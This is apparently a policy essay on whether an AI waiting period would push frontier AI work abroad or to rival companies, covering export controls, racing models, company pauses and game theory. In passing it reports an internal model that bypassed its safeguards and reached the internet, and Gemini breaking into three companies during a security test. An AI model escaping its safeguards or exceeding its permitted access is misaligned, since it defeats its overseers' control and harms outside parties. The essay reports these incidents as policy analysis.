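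In October 2026, the Institute for Progress estimated that remote access would provide about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that about three-quarters of the rented capacity was in Southeast Asia.

Not every Chinese developer moved its training abroad. DeepSeek trained in China on chips it had bought before the export bans, with help from Huawei engineers. Chinese law also bars the big companies from sending private data abroad, so when they customise a model with a Chinese client's data, they have to do that training in China.

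This is good evidence that training can cross a border when a rule restricts a location but leaves the customer free to go elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that American companies would do the same, because Chinese companies went abroad for better chips than they could get at home, while an American company would be leaving the country that has most of the world's AI compute. The Chinese shift also took years, under controls with no end date, and still accounts for only about a quarter of the country's capacity. Even so, the Oracle cluster is a reason not to assume that foreign sites will always be too small for frontier training.

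### How governments responded

In July 2025, before the United States closed the gap, Malaysia began to require permits for moving high-performance American AI chips out of or through the country, The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* reports. The United States had threatened to restrict Malaysia's chip supply. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. But the permits covered physical shipments, so Chinese companies could still rent chips.

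The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate cloud services directly by counting remote access to computing power as an export. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The new version was still pending in the Senate in November, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. By then, Chinese companies were contacting data-centre operators to reserve foreign capacity before any new restriction.

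The department didn't wait for the bill. On 16 November its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, released a rule that took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes how it works:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or certain other countries.
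- If a data centre starts providing such access later, it needs authorisation then, even for chips it has already installed.
- Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exemption for American companies that file monthly reports.

The rule's threshold is low. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at the computing power of about 750 H100 chips, or about one two-thousandth of Colossus 2. The rule counts linked data centres together, as The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes, so a company can't stay below the threshold by spreading the work over several connected sites. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or posts.

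BIS also claims that the October 2023 rule prohibited this kind of renting all along. Many companies had believed it was legal, and Tan called it "perfectly legal" in May 2026.

One large remaining gap is that a Chinese company can rent chips inside the United States, because selling chips to an American data centre isn't an export. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in other countries, since American intelligence agencies can more easily watch what happens in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would cover renting in either place.

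It is too early to say how well the rule works. Operators with Chinese customers have until about mid-February 2027 to get their licences, and BIS decides each application separately. Malaysia's trade ministry didn't yet know which customers in its data centres were Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators had never had to disclose this, and many had signed confidentiality agreements. A company that only provides the building and the power may not know who uses the chips.

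### The likely hosts

A country that wanted to attract developers avoiding a US waiting period would need spare power, advanced chips and a government willing to go against US wishes. On power, the United Arab Emirates shares the top of the Carnegie Endowment's ranking with the United States. *Compute Forecast* counts five gigawatts of announced capacity there and 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia.

Those are announcements, however, and large projects outside the United States and Europe may be less likely to finish on time. The best known is a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, part of the planned five-gigawatt campus. OpenAI and its partners announced it in May 2025. G42, an Emirati company, would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The partners expected the first 200 MW in 2026. Even if that stage is on schedule, it has less than a third of the power of Fairwater Atlanta, the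 fifth-largest American site. It could run a new model for research or handle a modest training run, but it couldn't replace OpenAI's campus in Texas.

The Gulf also depends on American permission to buy advanced chips. The United States has long required a licence to export them to most of the Middle East, and Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that this requirement stayed in place when the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Even if each chip were as powerful as five H100s, either company's full allowance would provide only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

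The US government can slow the growth of a Gulf campus by refusing the next chip export licence. It has less control over chips that have already arrived, because it can penalise an owner that breaks the licence conditions but can't easily take the chips back. If OpenAI operates the site, an American law can also apply to OpenAI directly.

Southeast Asia has more experience as a host. Malaysia's trade minister counts 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, according to The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026). All 99 sites on Epoch's list can together draw 20,400 MW, including cooling, so the minister's figure probably includes a lot of power for unfinished centres. Epoch's list includes two large sites in the Malaysian state of Johor.

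American companies could use this region more easily than they could use the Gulf. The November rule lets them send chips there without a licence if they report each month. Under present law, a developer could therefore expand in Johor to avoid a wait that applied only in the United States. Washington would at least learn from the reports that the chips had gone there, and could then withdraw the exemption.

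Malaysia has shown little interest in defying the United States. On 18 November its trade minister told data-centre operators to comply with the new rule, though the ministry was still asking the US government what the rule meant. Six days later, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that it suspects of diverting chips to China, and six related firms. Malaysia told operators not to host or serve any of them. Megaspeed has denied illegally diverting chips.

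Malaysia has reason to be cautious. BIS says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for those countries to get chips. The United States is also Malaysia's largest foreign investor. A government that values its chip supply has little to gain from sheltering one American laboratory for 90 days. It might be more tempted to do so if the American rule were permanent, especially if China could one day supply good chips instead.

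*Compute Forecast* also lists gigawatt-scale announcements in India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, which together with the Gulf projects total almost 24 gigawatts. It expects countries outside the United States, China and Europe to have about 11% of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade. If that is right, moving training to these countries to avoid a waiting period will be more realistic in 2030 than it is now, though their share of compute will still be small.

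### Rules on sites and rules on companies

Most of these escape routes exist only if the rule applies to a site. If a country barred data centres on its territory from using a new model for AI research for 90 days, a developer could still do that research in Johor or Abu Dhabi. The rule would apply there too if it covered companies based in the country, wherever they operate.

The November chip rule already uses the second approach. It depends on where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. A waiting period could use the same test for American developers. Amodei's proposed legislation could be written that way, since it would cover frontier companies. It should be easier to enforce than the chip rule, because American courts can reach the companies' executives and most of their staff and assets.

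A developer could then avoid the waiting period only by ceasing to be an American company. Moving its legal headquarters would be easy in principle, but a sensible law would also cover companies that do their research in the United States or sell their models there. The developer would therefore have to move its researchers and give up its American customers too. It would also lose the exemption that lets American companies send chips to the five newly controlled countries without a licence. A developer would lose far more by moving than by waiting 60 to 90 days.

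A harder case is a developer that stays in the United States but licenses its newest model to an independent foreign company, which then uses it for AI research. The developer would be obeying the waiting period while the foreign company did the restricted work. A waiting-period law would need its own ban on such transfers, because in November BIS removed the export control on the weights of advanced closed models along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule.

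Rules on companies also would not prevent substitution, because the law would not apply to a foreign rival that did no business in the United States.

### What companies did after threatening to leave

Companies have often warned that regulation would drive them away. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London that the company would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Abiri cites this threat as one example of how companies and governments use the race argument against regulation.

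Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. OpenAI announced an office in Dublin that September. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and in July 2025 OpenAI said it would sign the voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with it. The company stayed once the rules were final, though the threat may have had some effect, because legislators were still negotiating the text when Altman made it.

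In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that leaving wouldn't help, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so we don't know whether anyone would have left because of it.

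A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco, which suggests that leading developers won't give up the Bay Area's researchers and investors to avoid disclosure requirements. Their staying is weak evidence of how they would respond to a waiting period, though, because SB 53 doesn't delay development.

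Companies do sometimes move their headquarters. In July 2024, Elon Musk said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas because of a state law about transgender pupils. The next month he supported SB 1047, a California AI bill. A company that moves to Texas avoids some California rules, but it would still be subject to a federal waiting period.

In Europe, companies have more often kept a product back than left:

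- Google launched its Bard chatbot in more than 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after questions from the Irish data protection authority.
- Anthropic opened its Claude app to users in the EU in May 2024, ten months after the United States and Britain.
- Apple withheld its Apple Intelligence features from iPhones in the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. They arrived in spring 2025, about five months after their American release.
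- Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its coming multimodal models, which work with images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. The licence for its Llama 3.2 vision models then excluded developers based there.

These cases are evidence that companies will delay a product when they dislike or don't understand a rule, but not that they will move training. The companies had mostly trained the models in the United States already, and withholding one from Europe required no new data centre. The decision was also easy to reverse, and Google and Apple did so when they later released their products.

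A company can avoid the EU's AI Act by withholding a model from the EU, because the Act applies to models that companies offer there, wherever they train them. Withholding a model wouldn't avoid Amodei's waiting period, which restricts research use, not sales. Even if a company withdrew the model from every American customer, it would still have to wait before using it to build the next one.

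## What happens when one company waits and its rivals do not?

When one American company waits, development can shift to its American rivals within weeks, whereas a move abroad takes months or years. A programmer can replace Claude with Gemini or GPT in an afternoon, often by changing a few lines of code. Researchers can take a job at a rival across town, and investors can sell one company's shares and buy another's. The other American developers near the frontier already have the chips and data centres to take on the business that the waiting company gives up.

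Customers seem to move to newer AI models quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to its share prospectus, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Much of this must be customers moving from one Claude model to the next, so the figure doesn't show how many would switch to a rival if the next Claude were late. But Anthropic could not afford to lose many, because since late 2025 it has promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, and it owes the money even if sales fall.

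### Why companies race

A company may race even if it believes racing is dangerous, because it keeps the whole benefit of being first but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives an early mathematical model of this idea. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and a team can go faster by taking less care. The chance of disaster can rise with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also rises when the teams know more about one another's progress, a result the researchers called surprising.

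Li Gan, who built the model of a leading country and a follower, has a second model for competing companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). It covers the same period, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies chooses how much of its compute to spend on capability research. It spends 5% on safety research and the rest on customers. The company tries to maximise

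chance of no catastrophe × discount for arriving later × (own value + prize × chance of winning it)

Three companies compete for commercial leadership, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys all three. Each month of head start over a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival by about 1.08. A company that arrives a year before both rivals has a 55% chance of winning, up from 33% when all three arrive together.

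Gan then works out how much danger a month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. For a company in a race, the answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies (three), r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is the value of a month's head start in the contest (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (a half). The result is a reduction of about 8.3% in the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period. Under a common rule that delays everyone equally, the result is just r, or 0.25%.

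The difference has two causes. A company in a race takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed creates, which triples the weight of the discount rate to 0.75%. Competition for the prize accounts for the other 7.5 percentage points. A rule that applies to every company removes this competition because no company moves ahead of its rivals or falls behind them.

In the main example, three racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would suit them best, they would finish in 69 months and face a 6% risk.

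### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan also calculates what happens if one company holds back and the other two respond in their own interest. The last column of the table follows from his formulas but is not his own calculation.

| Research share of the company that holds back | Rivals' research share | Risk if one company holds back | Risk if all three do | Share of the common rule's benefit | Chance that the company wins the prize |
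|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% | 1% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% | 14% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% | 19% |

In this model, a company that holds back alone reduces the risk less than a third as much as the same rule would if all three companies followed it, and it gives up much of its chance of winning. But the risk still falls in every row of the table.

The rivals even slow down a little, because they have one less serious competitor to beat. If they had carried on at full speed in the first row, the risk would have been about 61%, so most of the improvement comes from the restrained company's own work. The rivals' reaction depends on the prize, though. For small amounts of restraint, they slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a company keeps without it, and speed up if it is worth less than that. Gan's example has a ratio of exactly three,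 so it doesn't show how rivals would react to a short wait.

The model also leaves out the kinds of leakage described above. Revenue doesn't affect the companies' choices, staff don't move, and every company's compute doubles every six months whatever its rivals do. In reality, a company that lost customers to a rival could buy fewer chips, and the rival could buy more. Gan also makes all three companies equally careful, so the model can't be used to test the claim that work moves to less cautious developers.

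However, the restraint in the table is far more severe than any wait Amodei has proposed. A company that spends 10% of its compute on capability research finishes about ten months late. Eli Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If one company were delayed by that much and its rivals didn't change their pace, its chance of the prize would fall from 33% to between 26% and 28% under Gan's formula.

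### How far to trust the figures

As in Gan's model of two countries, the 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on research, and then set κ to the value that made this their best choice. His model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race of that speed, but doesn't predict that companies will race.

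The 69 months come from a common rule that cuts capability research to 0.06% of compute, a rule no legislature is considering. If a common rule could delay the finish by only 12 months, the period would last 30 months and the risk would be 47%, much lower than the 75% at full speed but far above the 6% under the best common rule. The case for a common rule is also weaker if the danger is smaller. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the best common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69.

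The prospects for voluntary restraint are better in another 2026 model, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In Gan's summary, two firms choose how fast to advance while the safe level rises over time. They may race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high enough. Slowing down is harder to sustain when each firm can hide its capabilities.

This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that information made the race more dangerous. The results probably differ because their teams race only once, and a team that knows it is behind may cut corners. Firms that watch each other over time can respond if one of them speeds up. Frontier companies release models every few months, so they are probably closer to this second case, at least until one of them expects a decisive lead.

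### What the companies held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their own work in 2026, which gives some evidence on how much a lone wait costs.

| Step | What continued | Evidence of a competitive cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withheld Mythos, February to June | Sales of other Claude models | Amodei's estimate that it lost a large part of its lead |
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August | Smaller training runs and product work | OpenAI's word |
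| OpenAI paused its most capable models in September | Sales of existing models | OpenAI's word |
| OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September | Releases of smaller models | Google took first place in a ranking a month later |
| Anthropic put off pretraining from November to January | Other research, and sales | None visible yet |

Anthropic did not visibly lose customers by withholding Mythos, its best model, from the public. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, while the model was withheld, and by only 45% in the third, after the release. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, does not mention the delay when he explains the weak third quarter. He attributes it to several unpopular Opus models, concerns about data retention with another Claude model, the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and perhaps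 a seasonal dip.

OpenAI's August pause was narrow. The company stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it intended to release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It told Fortune (2026) that it had "incurred great cost" in adding safeguards. Part of that cost is the new monitoring, which adds about 20% to the compute bill of the work it covers. A rival without such monitoring can use that compute for research.

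The September pause came after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports, but didn't say how many customers or months it lost. Sales figures don't show this either. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter, when OpenAI paused twice. But a training pause would mostly affect sales later, when the delayed models should have come out.

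The clearest case of one company holding back while a rival moved ahead is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI stopped its rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. It took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which OpenAI and Anthropic had led for most of the year, and PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* gives its score as 59. Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 61. Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at 57.

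OpenAI might have kept the lead if it had released GPT-6.1 Astra, though nobody outside the company can be sure. But Google's release of Carbon was a case of catching up rather than leakage, because Google could hardly have trained the model in the month after OpenAI's decision and would almost certainly have released it anyway.

Google then began to win customers too. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models, daily spending on Google's models passed spending on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026. Head Topics' *「Gemini 4 Neon」が好調なGoogleがAIモデルへの支出額でAnthropicを抜きOpenRouterで首位に* (2026) reports that Google's Neon does coding tasks for about half the price of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Anthropic's pretraining delay can't have caused this, because the model it postponed would not have been on sale yet. But the switch shows that a company that waits could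 count on little loyalty from its customers.

If customers move to Google, the relative risk of the work done there is probably a little above one, and much lower than it would be if they moved to xAI. Google DeepMind came just behind OpenAI in the *AI Safety Index*. Google has also had accidents, including one in May when Gemini broke into three companies during a security test. Google disclosed this in September, only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

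Investors and staff have not obviously punished caution. Shares in AI companies fell on 14 September, after Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, according to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*. But Anthropic raised a record $81 billion in its November share sale, and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that its shares then rose by more than 10% on the day it announced the pretraining delay. The delay may have had little to do with the rise, because the shares had fallen the week before and Reuters reported the same day that the company was preparing an announcement on encryption. The year's best-known resignation was that of Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who left Anthropic because he thought the industry was going too fast.

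### The six-week delay

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days, which suggests a much smaller sacrifice.

Moving staff may have been the larger sacrifice. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from training and inference teams, to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

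Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay is real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asks whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replies that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. Records of how the company used its chips before and during the delay would be better evidence, and embedded evaluators might be able to check them.

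A third reader points out that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic gave up less by waiting in November than it would have in the spring, because one of its main rivals had already lost time.

### What company policies say about competitors

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

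OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements after a less careful rival's release. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Under Anthropic's policy, whether the company stops depends on the size of its lead, while under OpenAI's, how much protection the company requires depends on what a competitor has already done. OpenAI's conditions limit how far standards can fall, but they wouldn't prevent a gradual decline in which each company keeps its standards slightly above those of the worst one.

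In September Altman said that no American competitive pressure could justify recklessness. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports that he also conceded the old policies had focused on the release of finished models and given too little attention to training. The competitor clause has the same serious weakness, because a rival's release gives little evidence of the dangers in its training runs. OpenAI had said in August that it would revise the framework.

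Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if no other company does, but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. He also says the prospectus makes recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and predicts that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

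Within weeks of that filing, Anthropic postponed its pretraining run and adopted its 14-day wait, which was more than its policy required and more than Mowshowitz expected. But a company can drop a voluntary wait as easily as it adopted it, and longer waits would directly interfere with the plan Anthropic has presented to shareholders.

### Can one company's example raise standards?

Amodei argues that a careful company can make its rivals more careful too, which he calls a "Race to the Top". His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

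The best evidence from 2026 that one company's commitment can influence its rivals is the case of embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to them in September, and Altman said that day that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six companies signed an accord that calls for independent auditors or evaluators. Public alarm after the Hugging Face incident probably influenced these companies too.

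But letting evaluators in takes little time away from research. A wait is harder to copy because rivals gain if they don't. Hours after Anthropic's November measures, OpenAI responded with an essay in favour of limits that all laboratories would share. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI argued that a laboratory that slows down alone can't know whether the others are doing the same. OpenAI did not say in the essay who would check the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them.

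Amodei admits that his strategy involves a tension, because a leading company has more influence over others but staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off. In his view, Anthropic's example leads others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety, and even the best available safety practices are still far too weak. He notes that Amodei also says a company in second place can set an example, which weakens the case for staying in front.

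He also doubts that the reasons candidates give are reliable evidence. People who want to work at Anthropic may name a safety practice because they think it is the right thing to say, and rivals may then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

Other critics don't believe any example would work. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. Even leaving China aside, he said, Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk later endorsed Amodei's September essay, but endorsing an essay doesn't commit him to slowing down.

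Amodei's argument is fairly convincing for practices that are cheap or help with recruitment, but so far no company is known to have slowed down because a rival did so first.

### Why a common domestic rule is different

If a law makes all American frontier companies wait, a customer gains nothing by switching between them, since every company's next model is late. In Gan's model, only the differences between arrival dates affect who wins the prize, so an equal delay for everyone doesn't change any company's chances.

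However, the delay has to be the same for every company in practice. Amodei's wait would apply to a model that is much more capable than earlier ones. If a law compared each new model with the same company's previous models, every developer would wait after each major advance. If it compared the new model with all existing models, only the leader would wait and the others could reach the same level without delay, which would recreate the domestic race problem. Smaller companies, which Amodei would exempt, could also gain customers, though they would need much more compute to reach the frontier.

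A common rule also increases the reward for cheating, because a company that secretly keeps developing AI while its rivals wait gains ground on all of them. Without inspection, the most honest companies would fall furthest behind.

Gan finds that the contest would also end if every company published its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and in his model they all slow to the same pace as under the best common rule. But Chinese developers could read the findings too, so the United States would end the contest at home by giving up much of its lead abroad. The AI Futures Project prefers to start with a domestic rule and extend it to other countries later.

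### May companies agree to wait without a law?

American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose, and judge others under a "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against the benefits. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and standards work.

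Under antitrust law, an agreement to wait 90 days might count as a safety standard, but it could also be seen as a limit on output because the companies would be jointly promising to delay better products. A good purpose may not be enough to make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. An agreement that restricted only the use of new models in research, while still allowing their sale, would probably be easier to defend than one that delayed releases.

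Amodei said in September that companies could not coordinate their pace without a government exemption. Wired reported, according to Infobae, that OpenAI had been asking legislators whether a joint pause would break the law. Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption or a statute. He is right about a company that decides alone to pause, since it has made no agreement, but a joint promise is an agreement and could still raise the legal problem. Congress could avoid that problem by ordering the companies to wait, because they would then be obeying a law rather than a deal among themselves.

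### Why the White House Accord does not limit speed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
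- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast a company may train, use or release its next model. It says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Gan points out that doing so would make the audits compulsory but still let each company set its own pace. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even this may raise competition concerns.

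In Gan's model, better safety work makes companies race harder, because the same speed is now less dangerous. If all three companies raise their safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, they also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves no compute for serving customers. The risk falls from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety effort and a common speed rule, the risk would be about 4%.

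These figures probably exaggerate the effect, since real companies would not give up all their customers to go faster. The model also leaves out one way the accord might slow a company down. An auditor could find a serious problem, and the board committee could stop a training run until engineers fixed it. Whether a committee would do that while Google or OpenAI carried on would depend on the competitive pressure that the accord leaves in place.

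## When one country holds back, do others follow?

If a law made every American company wait, China could carry on developing frontier AI or choose to wait as well. Most estimates of what the United States would lose by waiting assume that China would carry on. If China waited too, the United States would keep its lead, and the wait would reduce the danger in both countries. People who disagree about how likely this is tend to have one of two game-theory models in mind.

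### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In both games, two rivals choose whether to wait or race, and each would rather both wait than both race. The numbers are illustrative and measure how good each outcome is for the country choosing.

| Game and choice | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: wait | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |
| Stag hunt: wait | 4 | 0 |
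| Stag hunt: race | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does. A country that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival waits, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2, although they would get 3 each if both waited. The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. In this game, a country does best by waiting if its rival waits and by racing if its rival races.

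The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in whether a country prefers winning alone to waiting together. That preference depends largely on whether its government expects the winner to be able to control the technology. New evidence about control could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, even if relations between the two countries stay the same.

Even in a stag hunt, a country needs some trust before it will wait. If it thinks its rival will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so it should wait only if *p* is above two-thirds. It needs less trust if waiting alone does less damage. If the lone waiter gets 1 instead of 0, perhaps because it has a long lead, *p* only has to be above one-half.

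John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar in *Pacing The Frontier* that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too, which is the situation in a stag hunt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed to have the prisoner's dilemma in mind on 8 September, when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, quotes the remark and suggests that Chinese cooperation might change his mind. That is possible, because a country in a stag hunt also races if it distrusts its rival. For the same reason, we can't tell from China's present conduct which game it thinks it is playing.

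Whether a rival follows a country that waits first depends on which game the two are in. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the rival sees the first country wait and races anyway. Countries that expect many more rounds can do better than both racing, as can companies that watch each other over time, unless one round might decide the whole contest. In a stag hunt, the rival's main reason for racing is fear that the first country will race, and a visible wait removes it.

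The United States doesn't know whether China would wait if it waited first. Suppose the United States values both countries waiting at 4 and both racing at 2, and both will race unless it moves first. If a failed attempt leaves it with 0, waiting is worth the risk only if the chance that China follows is above one-half. If it can stop after a short trial and still get 1.5, a chance above one-fifth is enough. A country with a lead of several months could therefore reasonably try a short wait even if it thinks China probably won't follow. But a wait that sacrifices little is weak evidence of a country's intentions, since one that secretly planned to race could do the same.

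### Carbon prices

Economists have measured leakage most carefully in climate policy. When one group of countries charges for carbon emissions, its factories may lose business to factories elsewhere. The group also buys less coal, oil and gas, which lowers world prices, so other countries burn more.

Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014) combined 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies of how much of a cut in emissions would be offset by increases elsewhere. The estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. With border charges, which make importers pay for the carbon emitted in producing their goods, the range was −5% to 15% and the average was 6%. A negative figure means that emissions elsewhere fall too.

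Later studies of the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, found even less leakage. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019) found no evidence of it in trade in manufactured goods. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) studied more than 1,100 multinational companies and found no sign that they had shifted emissions out of Europe. Jonathan Colmer and colleagues estimated that French manufacturers covered by the market cut their emissions by 14% to 16% without shrinking or outsourcing production.

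These results are reassuring partly because the policy was mild. Permit prices were low for much of the period, and the EU gave free permits to the industries most likely to leave. It started to replace those permits with a border charge only in 2026, so the studies can't show what a high price without free permits would do.

Other countries followed slowly, and many still have no carbon price. China opened a national carbon market in 2021 after years of advice from European officials, but its carbon price has stayed far below Europe's. None of the three studies found that foreign producers took over a measurable amount of European production.

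If AI development leaked at 14%, the average rate forecast for carbon, work elsewhere would have to be about seven times as dangerous as work at home for leakage alone to cancel the benefit of waiting. But there are good reasons not to apply the carbon rate to AI. Carbon costs are a small part of most manufacturers' expenses, so they give most manufacturers little reason to move. AI customers can also switch providers in an afternoon, far faster than a steelworks can relocate. And a lead in AI could decide a contest between great powers, while a steelmaker that gains some business gets no such advantage.

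The effect on fuel prices has a closer parallel in AI, because if American companies bought fewer chips during a long wait, more would be left for buyers elsewhere, except those barred by export controls. A border charge is harder to copy. The United States could ban AI products whose developers hadn't waited, which would protect American companies' sales at home, but a Chinese company could still use its newest model for research in Beijing.

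### Stem cells

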